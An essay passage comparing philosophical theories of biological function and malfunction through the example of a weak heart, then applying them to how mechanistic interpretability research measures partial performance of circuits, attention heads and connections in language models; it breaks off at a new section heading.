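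The main objection is that what is typical may be bad. Boorse admits that tooth decay and the thickening of arteries with age are awkward cases, and he favours counting injuries from the environment as diseases even if everyone has them. But the objection also applies to conditions that are common without being universal. *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (Thorell 2021) cites the philosopher Peter Schwartz's examples of a hip disorder that affects 30% of dogs in some breeds and a urinary disorder that affects more than 17% of men over 70. A cutoff at the lowest 2.5% would exclude most of these cases.

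The choice of reference class matters too. Boorse needs these classes because, for example, a testosterone level that is healthy in a man may be a sign of disease in a woman. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, calls their role "both central and dubious". The man's heart is weak for a 40-year-old but might be typical of men who are 80 or have had a heart attack. Boorse can reply that the body's design varies with age and sex. According to *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, Kingma's point is that values enter when someone has to justify applying the idea of dysfunction in one way rather than another.

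### The idle stomach

In 2010 Kingma raised a different objection, about situations in which an organ should do very little. In her example, as Thorell retells it, a woman called Carol relaxes after a meal and her digestive system works at full capacity. When she exercises, it almost stops, which is healthy. It also almost stops if she swallows a poison that paralyses it, but in that case the change is not healthy.

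Boorse seems to face a dilemma. If he ignores the situation, he has to call Carol's digestive system diseased when she exercises. If he asks what is typical in each situation, he has to call it healthy when she is poisoned, because paralysis is the typical response to the poison. Thorell points out that many ordinary conditions raise the same problem. Liver failure is typical after a paracetamol overdose, and scurvy is typical in people who lack vitamin C.

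The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that an incapacity may be abnormal even if it is normal to acquire it in a certain situation. While Carol exercises, her stomach keeps its ability to digest a meal once she stops. The poisoned stomach has lost that ability, which most people's stomachs have. By the same test, a heart that can't speed up has lost an ability, since a healthy heart slows during sleep but can speed up if the sleeper wakes and runs.

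Kingma objected in 2016 that this reply makes healthy pregnancy look like a disease, since pregnant women are less able to run, lift and bend than most women their age. Thorell answers that a woman who isn't pregnant would have the same difficulties if she became pregnant, so pregnant and non-pregnant women have the same dispositions and differ only in their situations. This answer works only if a woman's situation includes facts about the inside of her body, such as the presence of a fetus and her hormone levels.

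But the presence of a poison in the body is also an internal fact. Suppose the poison paralyses the stomach only while it is present. A healthy person's stomach would also stop if the poison were there, so it has the same disposition as the poisoned one. On Thorell's answer, the poisoned stomach would then be healthy. The answer works better for poisons that do lasting damage, because these change what the stomach can do after the poison is gone.

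Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, revised Boorse's theory to deal with Kingma's objection. In outline, their version has four clauses:

1. Functions are non-negligible contributions to survival or inclusive fitness, at times when a trait makes such a contribution.
2. The situations appropriate for performing a function are typical situations in which the trait contributes to survival or inclusive fitness.
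3. Appropriate rates of functioning are those that make adequate contributions to survival or inclusive fitness in the situations appropriate for that function.
4. Dysfunction is the inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The first clause of an earlier version of the theory, in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, required "typical" contributions rather than "non-negligible" ones. The change seems to be an improvement, since a contribution can be rare but important.

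For the heart, the third clause makes the greatest difference. At rest the man's heart moves more than the 3 litres he needs, so its rate is presumably appropriate, no matter how far below average it is. When he runs hard, it moves 14 litres but he needs 16. If hard running is an appropriate situation and anything below 16 litres is an inadequate contribution, his heart is dysfunctional. However, a man who gets breathless can usually slow down and survive, so someone still has to decide what counts as adequate. The fourth clause states only a threshold, but once we know the lowest appropriate rate, we can also measure how far a heart falls below it.

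Piccinini later conceded, in *Teleological Functions*, that this theory doesn't solve the problem of the idle stomach. A stomach stopped by exercise contributes the same amount to the organism's goals as one stopped by poison. He therefore added the functional trade-off. A body has limited resources, so it may have to neglect one function to perform a more urgent one. During exercise, blood goes to the muscles instead of the stomach, so the idle stomach isn't malfunctioning. Poison stops the stomach without any such trade-off, so the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning.

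This also gives a sensible result for the kidneys in heart failure. When the heart pumps too little, the body may divert blood from the kidneys towards the brain. The kidneys then filter less because of this trade-off, so the malfunction is in the heart rather than the kidneys. Applying the idea, though, requires knowing which functions are more urgent, and by how much.

### Ranking before drawing a line

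In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) thinks that how well one part works compared with another matters more than where health ends. He takes this emphasis partly from Schroeder, who suspects in *Rethinking Health* that the right theory of health is about who is healthier than whom. Hausman gives the example of two men with bad hips. George can walk only a couple of blocks before the pain is too great, while Peter can walk for miles but can't jog. We can tell that Peter's hip is healthier than George's without deciding whether Peter's hip is healthy.

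His definition compares two sets of capacities, *C* and *C*′, that a part might have. The part belongs to a system *S* with a goal *G*, in an organism of a given reference class. Assuming that the other parts work adequately and the environment is relevant, *C* has greater functional efficiency than *C*′ if and only if *S* is more likely to achieve *G* when the part has *C* than when it has *C*′.

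The goal can be survival, or it can be the goal of a smaller system, such as supplying the muscles with oxygen. (For a neural network, one candidate would be the training objective.) Suppose a typical heart has a 95% chance of supplying enough oxygen on a hard run, and the man's heart has a 30% chance. At rest, the chances might be 99.9% and 99.8%. The man's heart is less efficient in both cases, but only slightly at rest, even though it pumps 30% less blood than a typical heart.

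Hausman argues that one has to rank levels of efficiency before asking how common they are. Measuring how much hormone a thyroid gland releases doesn't show whether a gland that releases too much is better or worse than one that releases too little. A gland may also release too little because it gets too weak a signal from the pituitary gland in the brain, so one has to grade the thyroid by how it responds to the signal it gets. Similarly, a heart that fails to speed up may be weak, or the nerves may not be signaling it to.

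Boorse does use statistics to help draw a line, but Hausman reads him as measuring how far a heart's performance is below the median, rather than applying the 2.5% rule. Suppose that lack of exercise weakens the hearts of a third of 40-year-old men, so that on a hard run they pump 14 litres of blood a minute while the others pump 20. The lowest 2.5% cannot include all the weak hearts. The median is still 20, however, so on Hausman's reading all the weak hearts could count as diseased. But if two-thirds of the men had weak hearts, the median would be 14, and a weak heart would be normal.

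Hausman departs from Boorse here. He says that if the best performance is readily attainable, it defines health even if it is rare, as with teeth that have no decay. He also counts a level of performance that seriously threatens a system's goals as pathological, even if it is common. For him, the median is the standard only in the cases in between. So if exercise easily prevented weak hearts, Hausman would have a reason to call them unhealthy even if most men had them. But "readily attainable" is also a matter of degree.

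As Thorell points out, Hausman's definition only ranks parts, without giving the size of the difference. It can also rank them differently for different goals. One heart may give its owner a better chance of surviving for another year, and another a better chance of surviving for another 20 years. She therefore proposes a ratio:

survival-efficiency = (further life expectancy of a standard organism with the part's dispositions) ÷ (further life expectancy of the standard organism)

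The standard organism has, roughly, the longest life that many members of the reference class could easily have had without special medical help. Thorell's example is a 60-year-old man with acute leukaemia. If the standard organism could expect to live another 20 years, but only 0.2 years with this man's bone marrow, the marrow's survival-efficiency is 0.2/20, or 0.01. If a standard 40-year-old could expect another 45 years, but only 36 with the weak heart from our example, the heart would score 36/45, or 0.8. Thorell counts a part as pathological for survival if its score is at or below a threshold, which she sets by convention between 0 and 1, closer to 1.

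This scale is graded, but it suits some parts better than others. Thorell says it lets us compare a heart with a thumb muscle, each against its own standard. But a completely paralysed thumb would hardly shorten anyone's life, so it might score 0.999, far above the weak heart. The score therefore reflects a part's importance for survival as well as how well it works. It also combines rest and exercise in one number, so it can't show that the man's heart falls short only when he runs.

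### What selection favoured

On selected-effects accounts, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Karen Neander as saying that, roughly, a part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for.

Neander's formula gives a threshold. If selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, the man's heart doesn't malfunction, because it can do this at rest and while he runs. If selection favoured them for pumping enough blood for a hard run, his heart malfunctions even when he is sitting still, because it can't pump that much.

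Winning argues that we cannot use the history of selection to choose between such descriptions. He imagines mice whose hearing has become especially sensitive to the sound of a certain hawk. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent at that pitch, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. The mouse's hearing is working properly if selection favoured it for detecting sounds but malfunctioning if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, and the same history fits both descriptions.

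One possible standard is the amount of blood that successful ancestors pumped, which would give a degree of malfunction as well as a threshold. But as *Teleological Functions* notes, the history of selection is typically unknown, and we have no measurements of blood flow in early humans.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies raised a more basic objection, that accounts based on history cannot allow malfunction at all. Roughly, he argued that if selection favoured hearts because they could pump, then only hearts that can pump belong to the kind that has this function. A stopped heart doesn't belong to that kind, so it doesn't have the function of pumping and can't malfunction by not pumping.

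Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that historical accounts need adjusting. She proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, and argues that meeting them makes a part capable of malfunctioning. She thinks her proposal can also help "weak" historical accounts, which require that a trait was useful in the past but not that selection favoured it over an alternative. Membership conditions can answer Davies only if a part that doesn't work now can still meet them. Descent from hearts that pumped would be such a condition, since a stopped heart can meet it.

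Davies's argument is less of a threat to partial performance. A heart that pumps 14 litres can pump, so it belongs to the kind even on his reasoning, and one can ask how well it pumps. The problem returns if the kind includes only hearts that can pump at least 16 litres. The man's heart would then fall outside the kind, and it would have no function to perform at 88%.

Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, applies a historical standard to the whole organism, counting it as healthy if and only if it has the abilities it would have if all its traits with historically defined functions were fully functional. If the man can't finish his run but could with a fully functional heart, he is unhealthy even at rest. One could compare how far he can run now to how far he could run with such a heart, but this would grade the man and not his heart.

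### What keeps an organism alive

Organisational accounts take the standard from the living body. Unlike a rock, a body has to keep repairing itself and taking in energy to last, and its parts depend on one another for this. The brain needs blood from the heart, for example, and the heart needs oxygen from the lungs. A part's function is, roughly, to do what the other parts need from it for the body to survive.

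This seems to leave no room for malfunction, because the parts of a living body must be doing enough to keep it alive. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio answer by distinguishing two levels of norms. Constitutive norms concern what the parts must do to keep the body in its present state, or "regime". Regulatory norms concern how the parts must change when the body switches to another regime. A part malfunctions if it meets the constitutive norms but doesn't change as the regulatory norms require.

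Their example is a coronary artery, which supplies blood to the heart muscle. When a person is in danger, the nervous system prepares the body to run, and the artery has to widen. A stiff artery may carry enough blood at rest but malfunction because it can't widen enough. Similarly, the man's heart pumps more than the 3 litres he needs at rest, but when his nervous system prepares him to run, it reaches only 14 litres instead of 16. Moreno and Mossio say that functions are all-or-nothing but malfunctions come in degrees, so they could describe the heart as 2 litres short.

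Barandiaran objects that this account excludes obvious malfunctions. If the man's heart moved only 2.5 litres at rest, it would fall short without any change of regime, so on the two-level account it would not be malfunctioning. The account also cannot classify a failure of the highest-level regulator as a malfunction. If the man's nerves never signalled his heart to speed up, the fault would be in the nerves, but the definition applies only to the part that receives the signal. Barandiaran adds that bodies rarely switch between fixed regimes; heart rate, for example, goes up and down all day.

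His alternative starts from the conditions in which an organism can stay alive. He uses a simple model of a cell with two quantities, its store of useful molecules and its supply of food, and divides the possible combinations into three regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food supply stays as it is.
- In the precarious region, it will die unless the food supply increases fast enough.
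- In the terminal region, it is still alive, but it will die however much food it gets.

For each point in the precarious region, one can work out the smallest constant rate at which the food supply must increase to save the cell. Barandiaran calls these required changes the normative field. The closer the cell is to the terminal region, the faster the supply has to increase.

He then distinguishes three ways for a part to go wrong. A part is subfunctional if it changes things in the right direction but too slowly. It is malfunctional, in his narrow sense, if it changes them in the wrong direction or at random. It is nonfunctional if it has no effect when one is needed. For example, if a body is too cold, a part that warms it too slowly is subfunctional, one that cools it is malfunctional, and one that does nothing is nonfunctional.

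At rest, the man's heart delivers enough blood. When he runs, the flow has to rise from 3.5 litres a minute to 16, an increase of 12.5, but it rises by only 10.5. Assuming the actual and required increases take the same time, the heart delivers 10.5/12.5, or 84%, of the required change, so it is subfunctional. His heart would be nonfunctional if the flow stayed at 3.5 litres a minute when he started to run, and malfunctional if the flow fell.

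The body might compensate for the man's weak heart. His muscles could take more oxygen from each litre of blood, for example, which would hide the weakness. Barandiaran answers this objection by arguing that compensation can itself cause harm. If one kidney fails, the other does extra work, which can scar it over the years. Likewise, a heart that seems adequate at rest today might count as subfunctional if the body's way of compensating gradually damaged it.

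It is less clear why the man's heart should have to deliver 16 litres. If he is on a treadmill, he can step off and survive, though he would have fewer options if he were running from a bull. Barandiaran allows that an organism may meet its needs by a combination of changes, but he studies each part by holding the rest of the system fixed. The heart falls short if we hold the running fixed, but 14 litres may be enough if we let the man slow down. The standard therefore depends on what else we allow to change.

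### Where the verdicts differ

Applied to the same heart, the standards give the following verdicts.

| Standard | At rest (3.5 litres) | On a hard run (14 litres) | Degree or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role function alone | None | None | A quantity only |
| Typical efficiency | Flow within the normal range, but heart diseased because it is not ready to run | Flow below the normal range | A scale with a conventional threshold |
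| Appropriate rate | Appropriate | Dysfunctional, if running is an appropriate situation and 14 litres is inadequate | A threshold, from which one can measure a shortfall |
| Likelihood of reaching a goal | Slightly worse than typical | Much worse than typical | A ranking |
| Share of life expectancy | 0.8, for rest and running together | The same 0.8 | A degree with a conventional threshold |
| Selected effect | Depends on how one describes the effect | Depends on how one describes the effect | A threshold |
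| Two levels of norms | Functions | Malfunctions | A degree, but only after a change of regime |
| Normative field | No shortfall | Subfunctional | A degree, and a type of failure |

The accounts differ more sharply in unusual cases. Suppose every 40-year-old man's heart weakened to 14 litres on a hard run. On a purely statistical standard the weak heart would become normal, while on the organisational accounts it would still be 2 litres short. Or suppose a mutation gave one man's heart a new ability that helped keep him alive. Barandiaran argues that this ability would not at first count as a function on statistical or selected-effects accounts, because it is neither typical nor the result of past selection. On his own account it can be a function immediately, as long as it fits what the other parts of the body need.

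A threshold also gives a degree of performance if it specifies an amount. We can measure how far a heart falls short of "able to pump 16 litres a minute", but not of "able to pump blood". In our example, the heart delivers 70% of the typical flow, 88% of the flow needed for the run, 84% of the required increase and 80% of the standard life expectancy. The 88% helps explain why the man has to slow down, while the 80% is more useful for estimating how long he will live.

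## How interpretability research measures partial performance

Interpretability researchers often report percentages. They may find, for example, that a circuit recovers 87% of a model's behaviour, which is a measure of fit, or that one attention head accounts for 20% of it, which is a measure of contribution. Few of the field's standard scores measure effectiveness, although some experiments come close.

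### A circuit for choosing the right name

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause.

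The model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, apparently because it counts a success only when the right name ranks above every other token. So even the whole model's effectiveness depends on the criterion for success.

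Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, which work in three main steps:

- duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice;
- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject);
- name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's logit, perhaps because this reduces the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong. Backup name mover heads take over some of the copying when researchers ablate the usual name movers.

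### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average on sentences with the same structure but three different names. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may rely on receiving a typical value. The average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

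They then applied three criteria. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, *F* the average logit difference, and *C* ∖ *K* the circuit with a set of heads *K* also ablated.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other heads for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

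Faithfulness measures fit. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it reached 3.10, or 87% of 3.56.

Completeness also measures how well a circuit matches the model, but after the same heads are removed from both. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the whole task, a description that includes only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But when that circuit is ablated, the description predicts failure, while the model still does the task using the other circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time and found gaps of up to 3.09, so the circuit matches the intact model well but matches some damaged versions of it badly.

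The minimality score measures a head's contribution to the circuit. Removing any one head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. However, Wang and colleagues chose a suitable *K* for each head, so the scores come from circuits with different sets of heads already removed. The scores show that each head matters in some condition, but they don't rank the heads by their contribution in the intact model.

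The criteria can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the negative and backup name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their own did, but random ablations revealed much more easily that it was incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats accuracy and simplicity as separate virtues of an explanation. This distinction is useful for circuits because the whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete description of itself but an uninformative one.

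### What the percentages leave out

Suppose a model favours the right name by 4.0 units. With all its heads ablated it still favours that name by 0.5 units, and with only the proposed circuit intact, by 3.2. Many researchers now subtract the ablated baseline, which one can write as *F*(∅):

faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) ÷ (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)) = (3.2 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.7/3.5, or about 77%

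Wang and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline, so their method would give 3.2/4.0, or 80%. Whether the baseline is subtracted matters more when it is high. If the ablated model favoured the right name by 3.0, the circuit would supply only 0.2 of the remaining 1.0. Its faithfulness would then be 20% after subtracting the baseline, but still 80% without subtracting it.

Suppose ablating one name-mover head in the full model lowers the difference from 4.0 to 3.3. The head's contribution is then 0.7/3.5, or 20%.

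The 77% describes the circuit as a whole. The 20% depends partly on how often the head copies the right name, but also on how strongly its output affects the logits and on what the other heads do without it. Neither figure therefore shows how well the head performs its own function.

To measure effectiveness, a researcher has to say what the job is, find the inputs where it arises and count the successes. Suppose that the job is to copy the name that occurs only once, and that the head succeeds if it raises this name's logit more than the other name's. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, 500 contain one repeated and one unrepeated name and stop where the unrepeated name should come next. If the head succeeds on 450 of the 500, it is 90% effective. Dividing by all 10,000 sentences would give 4.5%, because it would count the head as failing wherever there was nothing to copy. (The researcher should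 check separately how often the head copies names when it shouldn't.)

Two more heads with the same job show how far the measures can diverge.

| Head | Fall in logit difference when ablated | Contribution | Success on the 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 20% | 90% |
| B | 0.07 | 2% | 98% |
| C | 1.05 | 30% | 70% |

Head B nearly always copies the right name, but its output is weak. Head C makes many more mistakes but has a large effect when it is right. Ranking the heads by contribution reverses the order given by how often they succeed. One could instead count a head as successful only when it adds a certain amount to the logit difference, such as 0.5 units, and head B might then do worst.

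Wang and colleagues measured the real name movers in much the same way. They calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a name, then checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head favoured most. The three name movers passed this test for more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But the test doesn't measure whether a head finds the right name in the first place. In the actual sentences, the name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. That isn't a success rate either, because the wrong name could have got 5% or 41%.

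Wang and colleagues also made the task harder by adding a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day." The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the model made this mistake only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. In the harder passages, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This may be the start of a graded explanation of the worse performance, though they say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

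### Scores over many circuit sizes

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually rank a model's connections, and researchers then choose how many to keep. To compare methods without fixing that number, *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combines faithfulness at several sizes into two scores. If *f*(*C*ₖ) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections, with the baseline subtracted, the scores are

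CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better when higher, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at zero. Both metrics are areas, which researchers estimate in practice by measuring circuits of a few sizes. The following example compares two imaginary methods at four circuit sizes, weighted equally.

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
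|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| CMD | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Method B's circuits can score above 1 because they leave out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. B therefore has the better CPR, but A has the better CMD because its circuits behave more like the full model.

CMD measures a circuit's fit to the model. CPR is closer to measuring the circuit's effectiveness at the task, since it doesn't penalize a circuit for outperforming the model. It also gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few connections, which resembles efficiency if connections are treated as the resource being used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does,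 including unwanted behaviour.

However, a circuit's measured size depends on how researchers count connections. Under the benchmark's rules, keeping an attention head counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD scores for the language model Llama 3.1. It notes that the benchmark deals with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, which are much larger than the single neurons in the paper's other tests.

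*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying a harmful component. Suppose four heads change the logit difference by +3, −1, +0.8 and +0.7, for a total of 3.5, and a circuit may keep two of them. A method that ranks heads by the size of their effect keeps the first two, giving a faithfulness of 2/3.5, or 57%. A method that misses the harmful head keeps the heads with effects of +3 and +0.8, giving 109%, much closer to 100%. The objection is fair for small circuits like this one, although a circuit that never included the harmful head would also describe the model poorly.

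### Dividing the credit

When researchers ablate one component at a time, the contributions need not add up to the whole. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. It averages what a component adds to every possible combination of the others. In its standard form, the Shapley value of component *i* is

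φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of components, *v*(*S*) is the performance when only the components in *S* are intact, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The weights make this the average gain from restoring component *i* if one restores all the components one by one in a random order.

Suppose that two heads together add 3.5 units above the baseline, while head A alone adds 3.0 and head B alone adds 2.0. Restoring A adds 3.0 if it is restored first and 1.5 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.25, or 64% of the total. Restoring B adds 2.0 or 0.5, so its Shapley value is 1.25, or 36%. Ablating the heads one at a time in the full model would give contributions of only 43% and 14%. The remaining 43% is performance that either head can supply when the other is absent. The Shapley value divides it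 equally between them, which is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the network.

Another drawback is the number of combinations. Dixit and colleagues analysed Mixtral, a language model with eight blocks called experts in each of its 32 layers. These 256 experts have about 10⁷⁷ combinations, so researchers can only estimate their Shapley values. Most combinations also lack about half the experts, which never happens when the model runs normally.

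The estimates were still useful for predicting the effects of removing experts. One expert in the first layer had a very high value, and removing it cut the model's average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%. Removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. On school maths problems, removing 70 low-value experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-value one. Removing the lowest-value expert slightly improved accuracy.

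Dixit and colleagues also trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some of them with regularisation, which discourages large weights during training. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the regularised networks' accuracy to chance, but the networks trained without regularisation still got about half the digits right. A neuron's contribution therefore depends partly on how training distributes the task across neurons. In the networks without regularisation, some neurons helped with certain digits and hindered others, so a neuron's average contribution can hide opposite effects.

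Researchers can estimate a unit's contribution with less computation by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.35, the estimated contribution is 0.7. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found this estimate prone to noise. For their main analyses they used Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over a series of steps from a baseline and makes the contributions add up to the output. In a network that classifies images, they found contributions concentrated in fewer units than activity was. A very active unit may contribute nothing, or may make the right answer less likely.

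### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Another approach, causal abstraction, uses patching to test whether a simple algorithm describes the causal steps inside a network. Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and then outputs the other name, and a researcher thinks a certain direction stores which name is repeated. She patches the direction's value from a sentence where "Mary" is repeated into one where "John" is repeated. If she is right, the model's answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

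Interchange intervention accuracy measures the fit between an algorithm and a network as the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The score doesn't reflect how strongly the network favors each answer, so a swap that barely tips the network toward the predicted answer counts as much as one that does so decisively.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this score on a copying task. Given a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model has to continue with D. To test whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, they swapped the last token's activations between sequences of rarer and more common words. In the four largest of their five models, the score was at least 0.94 for every pair of word groups, and almost the same as for swaps within a group.

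The score depends on the layer where one swaps the activations. It was zero in the first three layers, because the last token's activations did not yet determine the answer. By the final layers they largely do, so swapping all of them should change the output regardless of the mechanism that produced them. A high score there is therefore weak evidence about the earlier steps.

### The choice of ablation

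The 87% for the indirect-object circuit comes from one way of doing the experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher has to make, including which parts to ablate, which tokens to ablate them on and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made all the same choices.

They varied some of these choices while keeping the indirect-object circuit the same. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating heads and connections outside the circuit at every token also gave lower scores than following the token positions specified in the circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they ablated individual connections and followed the specified token positions,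 the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Yet this version best represents the original hypothesis, which is about particular connections.

A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages the logit differences before dividing or divides first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%, although it doesn't match the model on either sentence. If one divides first, the circuit scores 75% on one sentence and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real data, where some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such scores can occur when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the divisor is then close to zero.

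They also studied tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known instructions, to compare each circuit with the true mechanism. One calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so replacing it with information from another input changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, breaks the calculation. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic methods that left it out seemed to make mistakes. Those methods used replacement from another input, and when Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that is correct under replacement, all three were perfect.

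Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, which seems right. The replacement value works like Lipton's foil. Researchers who ablate with averages from similar sentences are asking why the model says "Mary" rather than another name, while those who ablate with zeros are also asking why it produces a name at all. Scores based on different ablations can both be correct, but they can't be compared as answers to the same question.

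### Components or connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the choice between evaluating connections and evaluating components had an even larger effect. They extracted 75 circuits from their five models, using five groups of words that covered rarer words, more common words and a natural mixture, and repeated each extraction three times. They then examined the core of connections shared by the circuits for all five groups.

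Suppose a head has 50 outgoing connections and the core includes three of them. An edge-level test keeps the three and ablates the other 47. A source-level test keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the core. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test and 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test. In the largest model, the two accuracies differed by 0.85.

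Bayat Makou and colleagues call the higher scores inflated, which is fair if someone uses them to claim that the selected connections are enough to do the task. But the source-level test measures whether the selected components are enough when they keep all their outgoing connections. A researcher may reasonably use it to grade heads, but shouldn't present the result as evidence for a particular set of connections.

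Repeating an extraction also produced a different circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same group of words, but the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. A connection's absence from one circuit therefore doesn't show that it contributes nothing. This leaves open whether any one way of dividing up the network is the right one.

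### Why the top-ranked connections are not enough

One might hope to build a circuit by measuring each connection's contribution and keeping the largest. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested this in a model of the fly's visual system, which is small enough to allow ablating every type of connection in turn. The model has 604 types of connection, based on maps of real fly brains, and researchers trained it to detect motion. Dhawan defined the effect of connection *j* as

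*e*ⱼ = (*M*(clean) − *M*(without *j*)) ÷ *M*(clean)

where *M* is the strength of the model's response. This is a measure of contribution without a subtracted baseline.

Dhawan used these measurements to check edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effects from slopes. When the method estimated the same kind of ablation that the experiment used, its ranking of the connections had a correlation of 0.872 with the measured ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. When it estimated the effects of setting connections to zero but the experiment replaced them with averages, the correlation was 0.126. The mismatch mattered less for identifying the most important connections, since the top 20 from the mismatched estimates included about 10 of the measured top 20, compared with 13 for the matched estimates.

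But even ranking connections by their true effects did not give a compact circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero and tested whether the model still responded correctly to at least six of eight video clips. A typical trained version of the model needed 320 of its 604 connections to pass.

Suppose a signal has to pass through connection X and then through either Y or Z, while connection W makes the output 10% stronger. Removing X stops the signal, and removing W weakens it slightly. Removing only Y or only Z has no effect, because the signal takes the other route. Ranking the connections by the effect of removing each one therefore puts X and W at the top, but a circuit made of only X and W carries no signal.

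Much smaller circuits seemed to work when Dhawan replaced the missing connections' signals with their averages on the same clip instead of with zero. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a set of connections that passed, typically only four or five. But only three of these sets contained any path from the model's light-detecting cells to its output. The average signals were supplying information about the motion that the circuit was supposed to detect.

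## Neural network components that partly perform a function

Researchers usually find that a component of a neural network performs its function only partly. For example, a neuron may respond to only some of the inputs it should, or an attention head may do most of a job while other components do the rest.

### Rules that cover some sums

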